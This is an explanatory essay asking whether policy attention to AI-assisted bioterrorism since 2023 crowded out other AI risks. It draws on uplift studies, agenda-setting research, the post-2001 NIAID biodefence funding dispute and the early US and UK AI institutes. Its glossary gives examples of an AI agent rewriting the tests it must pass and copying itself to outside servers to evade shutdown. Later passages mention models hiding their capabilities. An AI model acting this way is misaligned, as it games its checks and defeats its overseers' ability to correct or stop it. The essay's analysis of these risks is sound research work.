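# Did the focus on bioterrorism crowd out other AI risks?

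## The dispute and how it arose

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have treated biological weapons as one of the main reasons to test and regulate advanced AI. Critics say this emphasis crowded out other risks, which received less attention, testing or money than they otherwise would have. Defenders say it instead produced spillover, because work started in response to biological risks also helped address other risks.

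An early episode was a White House briefing in 2023. According to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small sealed container to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Casagrande said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe and suggested targets and weather conditions for an attack. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with the same scene. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives a different account, in which Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, questioned ChatGPT and packed the tubes, and a colleague took the box to the meeting.

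The prop was meant to show that expert knowledge had become easy to get. A commercial chatbot could name the right materials, and the prop contained them. It did not prove that a beginner could do the rest, since specialists had gathered the ingredients and the ingredients were unassembled.

Rocco Casagrande described his firm's tests of AI models to a Senate forum in December 2023, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. His staff wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, and asked the models each one at least ten times. The models answered almost all of them correctly at least some of the time. Versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier did much worse, so he expected the next generation to be more capable. But he also said that nobody had yet run a large enough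 experiment to show how much the models help compared with ordinary tools. He did not want people to view AI safety "with a narrow lens", although he was thinking mostly of other abuses of biology, such as collapsing an ecosystem.

### Terms

- Biological misuse is the deliberate use of AI by people to make or spread a harmful pathogen or toxin. Police in Gujarat, India, accused a doctor of trying to extract ricin from castor beans, and an investigator told The New York Times that the suspect had sought advice from ChatGPT.
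- CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI rules often group together. A rule that covers both nerve gas and engineered viruses is a CBRN rule.
- Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. An agent whose task is to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests.
- Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An agent might copy itself to outside servers, where a shutdown order does not reach it.
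- Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, without one malicious user or one faulty system. Two armies might each hand decisions to software because each fears that the other will be faster.
- Uplift is the added ability that an AI system gives a person over what other tools and sources already provide. If beginners with a chatbot finish a laboratory task more often than beginners with only a search engine, the difference is uplift.

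Misuse and misalignment are easy to confuse because both can end in catastrophe. Misalignment can cause harm without anyone intending it, while misuse requires a person who wants to do harm, and even a perfectly obedient model can help that person.

### Four complaints

There are at least four complaints about the focus on biology, though people often speak of them as one, and some have clearer advocates than others.

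The most explicit claim of displacement concerns social and structural harms, though it covers only the military and surveillance part of that much wider group. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) wrote in *Mind the Gap* that the focus on CBRN weapons had "occluded a much-needed conversation regarding present uses of AI for military systems", by which they meant surveillance, intelligence and the selection of targets. They argued that worry about hypothetical weapons led policymakers to favour thresholds based on the computing power used in training, and limits on publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither measure keeps personal data out of commercial models, and that data could be used for military targeting.

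Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, think that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and neglects chemical weapons, explosives and states. Richard Moulange, from the same think tank, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, saying that the field focuses on the wrong threat actors. Other biosecurity experts disagree about the priority. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to put pandemic-level risks first when it evaluates biological risks.

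Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, comes closest to arguing that the focus on bioterrorism crowded out work on misalignment. In August 2025, after four companies had said that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, he wrote *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* for AI Lab Watch. He called misuse through a company's own servers "relatively unimportant" next to misalignment and the theft of model weights, and he thought the companies were much less on track with those. His reasons were that developers largely know how to block misuse, that safeguards only need to stop a model from giving more help than open or stolen models already do, and that companies could stop wide deployment if misuse became serious. He was ranking risks, though, and did not say that the focus on biology caused the shortfall. To support that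 claim, someone would have to show that companies would have done more about misalignment if they had worried less about bioterrorism.

No prominent critic seems to have argued in print that the focus on biology left governments unready for cyber risk, though the complaint would have been a natural one after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Cyber risk had always been part of the discussion. The declaration that countries signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 named cybersecurity and biotechnology together. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, notes that cybersecurity experts had been giving warnings for years, and it treats the Mythos episode as a reason to prepare more for biological risks.

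These complaints are hard to accept together because their remedies compete. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to focus on current military use of AI instead of hypothetical weapons. Hersman and Nelson want tests for more kinds of weapon. Stein-Perlman would put more effort into problems that don't involve terrorists.

Other displacement arguments point in different directions. The Georgetown research centre CSET warned that attention to AI alone could distract from basic gaps in biosecurity, which exist with or without chatbots. Junaid Nabi complained that spending on natural pandemics crowds out defences against deliberate attack. Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes this complaint and partly disputes it. Mauroni's own worry is closer to the reverse, that money will go to a remote threat of AI-assisted terrorism when a natural pandemic is much more probable.

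### The opposing claim

The case for the other side is that officials could act on a concrete threat, and that what they built was general.

A warning that AI may one day slip out of human control gives officials little to act on, whereas they can test whether a chatbot could coach a novice through making a virus, and they know what kind of experts to hire for it. Once a government has a team of testers with access to unreleased models, that team can look for deception or hacking as well. On this view, the focus on biology did not draw on a fixed supply of resources, because without it there might have been no testing team for misalignment researchers to share.

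The closest thing to a worked version of the argument is Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Holden Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of an if-then commitment: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. His extended example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model would have to do two things:

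1. deploy it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice;
2. store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights.

Karnofsky thought a commitment like this could appeal both to people who expect the capability soon and to people who doubt it will ever come, because the doubters would lose little beyond the cost of running tests. It would also give the tests' designers something definite to measure.

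Little in the protections against bioterrorism is specific to biology. Karnofsky points out that many threats call for the same measures, such as securing model weights, and thinks it plausible that these measures would also help against risks nobody has noticed yet. The 2023 US executive order on AI listed cyberattacks and the evasion of human control alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky also suggested that governments create institutes that can hire qualified people but have limited powers, which governments could later expand or reduce.

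One reason for caution is that Karnofsky discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president. Another is that, as he concedes, if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many smaller incidents. Many structural harms build up this way, so even a successful spillover might never help the people with the most explicit complaint.

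### Why biology came first

The focus on bioterrorism arose partly because a successful biological weapon could kill millions. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might "fill in all the missing pieces" for large-scale biological attacks. According to Fox News, he added that Anthropic had briefed officials on this and that they all found the results disquieting. In January 2026 he still wrote that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about", because of its destructive potential and because it is so hard to defend against.

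Bioterrorism was also a familiar threat. Officials already knew about the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 and about Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had experimented with biological weapons. States had agreed a treaty against such weapons in 1972. Unlike misalignment, the danger of a terrorist with a virus needed no explanation.

Biosecurity was also an established profession, and nothing comparable existed for loss of control. Anthropic could approach Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's firm, whose staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Biosecurity experts already described an attack as a chain of stages, from an intention to a live pathogen to its release, and testers could turn each stage into questions for a model.

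By early 2024 the threat had quickly "captured the minds of federal policymakers", according to *AI Biorisk*, an essay in Hyperdimensional by the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball disapproved of this and objected that Anthropic had kept its deeper research from the public. He thought governments should control DNA synthesis equipment and laboratories instead of software.

### How large is the uplift?

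The size of the threat is itself in dispute. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it did not support the popular concern. In the best-known early study, students used chatbots to plan an attack, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. When researchers at RAND, an American research institute, added that comparison in a study of 45 participants, the groups with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. Casagrande, whose firm worked on the RAND study, had reported a preliminary advantage in the operational parts of the plans, but not in the science. OpenAI also found no significant benefit from AI access in a study of 100 participants. Some of the reviewers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the weaknesses they describe are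 clear from the studies' designs.

These studies all tested planning rather than laboratory work. The most direct later evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, although the group with AI did better at 16 of 17 steps. One of the researchers, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), contrasted this with an early 2025 result in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology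 experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Evidently a model can do very well on such questions without making a beginner competent in the laboratory.

Sceptics and worriers can both use this result. The models in the trial date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best ones. People also disagree about who would benefit from AI. Mauroni grants that it might help with growing and storing a pathogen but sees obtaining the right strain and dispersing it as the big obstacles. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who reviewed chatbot transcripts for The New York Times, agreed that turning a virus into a weapon is a major obstacle. For that reason, he thought logistical advice could help skilled biologists, which a trial of novices cannot settle. Participants at a 2025 roundtable cautioned against overconfidence in either direction, according to the Federation of American Scientists'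 *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

Whether the focus on bioterrorism crowded out other AI risks does not depend on how much AI helps would-be attackers. Effort could have been drawn away from other risks even if the biological threat was large and real, and concern about an exaggerated threat could still have attracted funding for useful institutions. The size of the uplift matters more for judging whether any displacement was worth it.

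### Timeline

- 2023: Casagrande shows officials at the White House complex a box of pathogen ingredients.
- 25 July 2023: Amodei warns a Senate subcommittee about AI-assisted biological attacks.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- 25 January 2024: RAND announces that current AI does not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack.
- February 2025: The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute; its US counterpart becomes CAISI in June.
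- May to August 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI say that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities.
- February 2026: Active Site's trial finds no significant advantage for novices with AI on the core laboratory tasks.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, and cyber risk moves to the top of the US AI policy agenda.

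## How attention to one risk can displace or support another

Concern about bioterrorism could have crowded out other AI risks in at least four ways, each involving a resource that people cannot quickly expand.

1. Agenda space. A legislative committee holds only so many hearings in a year. If its members spend a two-hour hearing on AI talking about pathogens, they hear nothing about AI agents that deceive their users.
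2. Fixed budgets. An agency that already has its money for the year can start a new programme only by cutting an old one. The legislature may put this right a year later, or it may not.
3. Scarce experts. Few people can design a good test of a leading AI model, and training more takes years. An engineer who spends the spring on a virology test does not spend it on a test for deception, and extra money may only push up salaries.
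4. Rules that fix a category in place. Once a law or a company policy lists the risks that staff must test for, they work through that list for every new model. Anyone who wants to add a risk has to win an argument first, even if the listed risks no longer matter most.

Attention to one risk can shape funding, hiring and rules. Officials who hear mostly about biology may ask for a biology budget, which pays for biologists, who then help write rules about what they know. But each step can fail to lead to the next. A minister who is briefed repeatedly on viruses may still fund a team that tests AI for many kinds of risk.

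### Competition for attention

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. In its model, problems compete for places in the media and other arenas of public discussion, and each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can hold at once. The arenas are linked, so success in one leads to success in another, as when a newspaper story prompts a hearing, which prompts more stories. A problem also needs sustained drama to keep its place. Casagrande's box of test tubes provided this kind of drama for bioterrorism, but misalignment can't be shown in a meeting with a physical object.

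In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) described agenda-setting as a zero-sum game, in which a new issue gets onto the agenda only at the expense of another. Zhu distinguished the agendas of interest groups, the media, the public, individual policymakers and the government as a whole, and thought the room for issues shrinks from the first to the last. An American network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. When people could name as many important issues as they liked, they named four or five at most, on average. The government's agenda was the narrowest, and Zhu thought budgets were the best measure of it.

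To test this, Zhu took three issues that dominated American polls between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. Zhu counted the stories about each on the front page of The New York Times and on three networks' evening news, week by week, and compared them with polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. For a single rival issue, the model is:

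ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of people who name the issue, ΔP is the change in P, and M is the amount of news about the issue. Q and N are the same measures as P and M, but for the rival issue. All the quantities on the right come from the previous period, and b and c measure how strongly people respond. The first term represents recruits, who switch from the rival to this issue because of news about it. The second represents defectors, who switch the other way.

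News about the deficit and news about the war each drew concern away from the other problem with similar strength, as the theory predicts. Deficit news had this effect around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news had it after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. But more news about either problem increased concern about the recession. Zhu thought this was probably because reporters on those stories often speculated about damage to the economy. So coverage of one problem can raise concern about another when people see a connection between them.

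*Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) covered a much longer period, using Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020. It again found that public issues were "essentially competitive", although some helped each other, and that this balance did not change over the six decades.

One weakness of this evidence is that the question itself creates some of the competition, because a person who can name only one most important problem has to drop an old answer to give a new one. It is also unclear whether biological misuse and misalignment compete in the way a war and a budget deficit do. A member of the public or a busy senator may see the two AI risks as a single issue, so news about either could raise interest in both.

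### Does worry run out?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so as they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Researchers call this the finite pool of worry. If this held for officials, displacement would be very hard to avoid. Even in a government with plenty of money, staff who came to care more about viruses would care less about loss of control.

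Some early support for the idea of a "finite pool of worry" came from studies of economic downturns, when concern about climate change seemed to fall. COVID-19 allowed a much harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But people talked about it less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

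*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. The paper concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

Not all the results agree. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, reviewed studies that found a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. They described an experiment in which reminding Europeans of COVID-19 or Russian aggression lowered their support for climate policies. They also set out a rival hypothesis, that a severe crisis makes people more alert to other dangers.

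If attention to a risk can fall while worry about it doesn't, asking officials how much they fear misalignment won't reveal much about whether bioterrorism has crowded it out. They could fear it as much as ever and still never get round to discussing it.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most relevant experiments on AI itself. They tested whether stories about AI escaping human control and causing a catastrophe make people care less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The three preregistered online experiments took place between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans, including 1,500 from the UK. Participants in the main groups saw five headlines with opening lines, all on one subject: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group saw none.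 ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought the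 immediate harms were more likely than the existential ones.

The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in citing this work as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying only that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. Participants could rate every risk highly without giving anything up, but people setting a budget have to make trade-offs. Participants also read only five headlines, whereas officials have had years of briefings. The experiments compared existential risks with everyday ones, so they cannot show whether concern about bioterrorism distracts people from misalignment. They do make it less likely that fear of one AI risk automatically drives out fear of another, but one risk could still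 displace another in budgets, staffing and rules.

### How spillover works

The simplest way attention to one risk can support work on another is by bringing in new money. A legislator who would never vote for research on misaligned AI may well vote for defence against bioterrorism. If the alternative was no money at all, work on other risks loses no funding, and it benefits if any of the new money is spent on it.

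Research on other AI risks is most likely to gain from work on bioterrorism through staff and methods. To test whether a model can help with a pathogen, a team needs access to the model before release, versions of it that don't refuse dangerous questions, software for running it through long tasks, and a way to grade the results. Most of that is equally useful for testing hacking or deception, but a trial that compares novices in a laboratory is of little use for studying deception. Biology testers can also usually assume that the model is trying to answer, while misalignment testers have to consider that it might be hiding what it can do.

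Legal authority can also transfer from one risk to another, depending on the law's wording. If a law lets an agency demand a company's test results for any serious risk to public safety, officials can use it to ask about loss of control, even if Parliament or Congress passed it with viruses in mind. They can't do this under a law that covers only CBRN weapons, which instead keeps official attention on that category.

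Testing for one risk can also build trust between companies and governments. A company that has shown a government an unreleased model, and has seen nothing leak, has less reason to refuse the next request. The two sides also already have contracts, secure systems and people who know each other. Biology is an easy place to start because both sides want the model to be useless to terrorists. They may find it harder to agree on a test whose result could embarrass the company or delay a product.

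Displacement can happen at once, because a tester who moves to biology leaves other work. Spillover benefits come later, once a team has been through a few rounds of testing. The same institution could therefore show mostly losses after six months and mostly gains after three years.

### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out means that a risk received less attention than it otherwise would have, which is easy to mistake for receiving less than it did before.

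Suppose total effort on AI risks is 100 units, including 10 on biology. Then bioterrorism becomes a leading concern, effort on biology rises to 40, and the total rises to 150. Suppose also that AI was becoming more important anyway, and that without the new concern the total would have reached 130, with biology keeping its 10% share.

| | Before | After, with the focus on biology | After, without it |
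|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 100 | 150 | 130 |
| Biology | 10 | 40 | 13 |
| Other risks | 90 | 110 | 117 |
| Other risks' share | 90% | 73% | 90% |

The other risks would have had 117 units without the focus on biology, but they had 110, so the focus crowded out 7. A critic could correctly point out that their share fell from 90% to 73%, and a defender that they grew from 90 units to 110, but neither comparison measures how much was crowded out.

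Another calculation gives the same number. The focus gave biology 27 more units than it would have had but attracted only 20 units of new effort, so the remaining 7 came from other risks. In general, crowding out equals the extra effort biology received minus the new effort the focus attracted. If the focus attracted more new effort than the extra amount biology received, the other risks gained the difference.

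The answer depends heavily on the last column, which nobody can observe. If the total would have reached only 110 without the focus on biology, the other risks would have had 99 units, so they gained 11. If it would have reached about 122, they neither gained nor lost. People who agree on every recorded figure can therefore disagree about whether crowding out occurred, if only some of them think governments would have paid attention to AI anyway.

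The table also counts each unit of effort toward only one kind of risk. If some of the biology work also helps with other risks, the loss is smaller. About 26% of the 27 extra units of biology work would have to help with other risks to make up for the 7 missing units.

Each channel calls for its own kind of evidence:

- For agenda space, a rise in talk about biology is not enough. Talk about other risks has to have fallen, or to have grown more slowly than it was likely to. The cleanest cases follow a sudden event that drew people to biology and had no bearing on the other risks.
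- For budgets, the main thing is where the money came from. Documents may show that an agency moved it from an existing programme, or that legislators would have spent it on something unrelated to AI.
- For experts, it helps to know what particular people did before and what else they would have worked on. Unfilled jobs in misalignment testing would count for something, provided that the missing candidates had gone into biology. A virologist who joins an AI institute has not left misalignment research.
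- For rules, one can read the text and then look at what staff do with risks that it leaves out. An early draft that covered more risks than the final version would be strong evidence, if biology was the reason for the cut.
- For spillover, someone has to point to a particular team, tool or power that began with biology and later served another risk. Even then, governments might have built it anyway in response to something else.

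### American biodefence after 2001

Scientists had a very similar dispute twenty years earlier. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters, the US government greatly increased its spending on research into biological weapons. Most of the new money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that studies infections. Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in the 2001 fiscal year to $1.6 billion in 2004.

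In early 2005 hundreds of microbiologists, organised by Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, sent an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds to Bioterrorism Research* reported 758 signatories, all of whom had received NIH grants or helped to award them. The signatories had compared the number of NIAID grants from 1996 to 2000 with the number from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497, while grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457 and grants for harmless microbes that scientists use as models fell from 490 to 289. The signatories called this a diversion of money from public health. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 of NIH's own scientists then criticised its priorities as well, and that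 Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers.

NIAID rejected the charge in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Some of its objections were about how the signatories had counted grants. They had looked at grants from four review panels, while about thirty panels were by then reviewing work on bacterial physiology. They had searched a database of abstracts, in which the word "plague" appears in many projects that don't study plague. Their second period was also eight months shorter than their first. This last point is fair but explains only part of the fall, because the shorter period would reduce the number of grants by about 13%, and the signatories had found falls of 27% and 41%.

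NIAID's main reply was that the biodefence money was new. Its spending on everything else had risen from $1,744 million in 2000 to $2,646 million in 2005, an increase of 52%. As in the worked example, the amount rose while its share of the institute's budget fell, from 98% to 61%. In place of the missing column, NIAID pointed to spending on work other than biodefence across the whole of NIH, which grew by 50% over the same years. The institute's other research therefore did about as well as one would expect had there been no biodefence programme. NIAID also said that the administration had already decided to spend the $1.5 billion added in 2003, and that the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it if NIH had not.

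This is good evidence against large-scale displacement of money, though it comes from the organisation under criticism. But the number of NIAID research project grants outside biodefence fell from a peak of 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID attributed the fall to the rising cost of existing grants at a time when its budget had stopped growing quickly.

It also described several kinds of spillover. Biodefence money paid for work on SARS, influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and food poisoning. General microbiology funds had previously paid for anthrax and plague research, so moving that research to the new biodefence budget left more for other microbes. Funding for tuberculosis research rose by 105% between 2000 and 2004, although NIAID credited this partly to the general doubling of the NIH budget. NIAID, which already had a biodefence programme, also took on a different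 class of weapon. In testimony to a House subcommittee, NIH (2005) reported that in 2004 the health department had given NIAID the job of developing treatments for radiation exposure.

#### The anthrax vaccine

NIAID's reply omitted an episode in which it had clearly moved money. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, reported that the administration had told the institute to pay for a new anthrax vaccine, including 25 million doses, and that officials had agreed to add $250 million to its budget to cover this. Congress removed the money because it did not think NIH should be buying medicines, but it left the requirement in place. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, called it "an unfunded mandate".

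The cost was $233 million over two years. For 2003, Fauci took half of that year's share from biodefence and half from AIDS and other research. To find the money, the institute shortened grants by six months, so a five-year grant lasted four and a half years. If the two years' shares were equal, about $58 million came from outside biodefence, or 2.4% of what NIAID spent on other research in 2003. For 2004, Fauci planned to take the full share from the biodefence budget.

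Crowding out happened on a small scale in the same year that more than $1 billion of new biodefence money arrived. Congress could expand the budget over several years, but a mid-year order had to be paid for from existing funds.

#### The smallpox vaccination drive

In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, in case terrorists or a hostile state had obtained the virus. Local staff had to carry it out. *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the first-stage target as about 500,000 volunteers in 30 days. State and local health authorities had less than three weeks to write their plans and less than two months to prepare. After ten weeks they had vaccinated 31,297 people, about 6% of the target.

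Many health workers worried about side effects and about who would compensate them for any harm. Then doctors reported heart inflammation in some of those vaccinated, and far fewer people volunteered. Nearly 40,000 people had been vaccinated when a federal advisory committee recommended winding the programme down in June 2003 (Institute of Medicine, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program*, 2005).

Many of the authorities running the programme told GAO that they lacked the resources for it. Congress voted extra money in mid-April, almost three months after vaccination began, and until then departments relied largely on their existing staff. The National Academies' *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s Smallpox Vaccination Program* recorded concern that the programme was reducing essential public health services. It also quoted a warning that smallpox may have "drawn attention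 away from the wide range of other agents" that terrorists could use. Hersman and Nelson now make a similar point about viruses and chemical weapons.

These are reports of concern and don't measure what health departments left undone. GAO did not survey the authorities. Displacement is still plausible, because a county can't train new nurses in three weeks. Preparing for smallpox also had some benefit. In May 2003 an outbreak of monkeypox, which is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus, reached the United States, and the Institute of Medicine treated it as a test of how well the country had prepared for smallpox.

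#### Influenza and COVID-19

Some of what the government built for biodefence was later used against natural pandemics. The national stockpile of medicines supplied states with antiviral drugs and masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic. High-containment laboratories in Galveston and Boston, which NIAID helped fund after 2001, worked on the coronavirus in 2020. But the stockpile ran short of masks that year, so resources that help in one pandemic may not be available in the next without continued funding.

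The country might have been even better prepared for a pandemic if Congress had spent the biodefence billions directly on influenza and coronaviruses. But Congress voted the money after an anthrax attack, and might never have approved it for influenza. The dispute over AI has the same difficulty, because nobody knows what governments would have funded if bioterrorism had not alarmed them.

#### Does the comparison hold for AI?

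The episode shows that displacement and spillover can happen together. NIAID gained new money, lent some of it to other diseases and still cut short the grants of AIDS researchers. The episode also suggests looking for crowding out in AI where small teams that can't hire quickly get sudden orders. A government testing institute that has to check a new model for biological risks within days of getting access is in a similar position to a county health department in January 2003.

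The case for spillover is probably weaker in AI than it was in microbiology. Bacteria have a lot in common, so research on how anthrax resists a drug can help with a hospital infection. A set of virology questions and a test for deception share much less, mainly software, access to models and people. NIAID's case was also helped by loosely defined lists of microbes, which allowed work on influenza and tuberculosis to count as biodefence, whereas research on misalignment would not count as work on biological weapons.

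Displacement is also harder to measure at the British and American AI institutes than at NIAID. NIAID had a separate budget line for its other research from before the anthrax letters, and could compare it with the rest of NIH. The AI institutes did not exist before 2023, so they have no earlier funding for misalignment to use as a baseline.

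## How the American and British institutes changed

Without an earlier baseline, the most useful comparison is between the two institutes. The US Department of Commerce announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, and the UK launched its own the next day, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Both governments were worried about biological weapons. Both governing parties lost elections in 2024, and their successors renamed the institutes in 2025. The British institute, AISI, went on to build a large programme on misalignment, while the American one, CAISI, received a short official list of example risks that omits misalignment. If an early focus on biology were enough to crowd out work on misalignment, it should have done so in both countries.

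### What the founders promised

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the British government announced in April 2023. In its first progress report, that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave two examples of AI risks: AI that writes software well could increase cybersecurity threats, and AI that models biology well could escalate biosecurity threats. But it also brought in people who worked on preventing misalignment. David Krueger, who led a research group on the subject at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's team for aligning language models, joined the advisory board. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also joined the board.

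The first partners were similarly mixed. ARC Evals, now METR, had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could replicate on their own. Heidy Khlaaf was to lead the work on AI and cyberattacks at the security firm Trail of Bits. Khlaaf was later first author on *Mind the Gap*, which blamed the focus on CBRN weapons for the neglect of military AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that by the end of October the partners also included Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, and Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific.

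AISI's work covered both biology and misalignment before it had that name. The UK government also planned the summit around both misuse, such as biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control. This weakens the simplest version of the spillover argument, in which the work on biology comes first.

The promise at the launch was broader still. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials said that AISI would be "exploring all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The science department, DSIT, then named four areas for early tests in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

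1. capabilities that could help malicious people, for example in cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation;
2. effects on society, including bias, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy;
3. the strength of the safeguards on AI systems;
4. abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving people, replicating or creating more powerful AI.

Biology was one item in the first area. Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, told a House of Commons committee that he considered unacceptable bias in an AI system a safety risk.

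The American institute began with even less emphasis on biology, at least on paper. The US Department of Commerce placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. According to the department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to evaluate new risks and "address known impacts". The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists privacy and reducing algorithmic discrimination. The announcement did not mention biological weapons, but the institute was also to carry out duties under Biden's executive order, which did mention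 them.

### First teams and tests

When Ian Hogarth took over as chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI models. By February 2024 AISI had 23 technical researchers, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). Hogarth also announced two new research directors. Geoffrey Irving had led a team at Google DeepMind that worked on aligning AI systems more capable than people, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would study effects on society. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms whom the Taskforce had recruited three months earlier, would not stay as a research director, partly because of other projects.

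UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published the same month, set out the institute's first testing plan. The plan covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. Within misuse, AISI would concentrate on two workstreams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyberattack. AISI said it had chosen areas where the risks were significant and plausible, and where it or its partners had expertise. The need for expertise favoured biology, because there were already specialist firms to work with, and self-replication, because ARC Evals had worked on it.

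AISI also described some of the studies that it and its partners had carried out around the time of the summit:

- On 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
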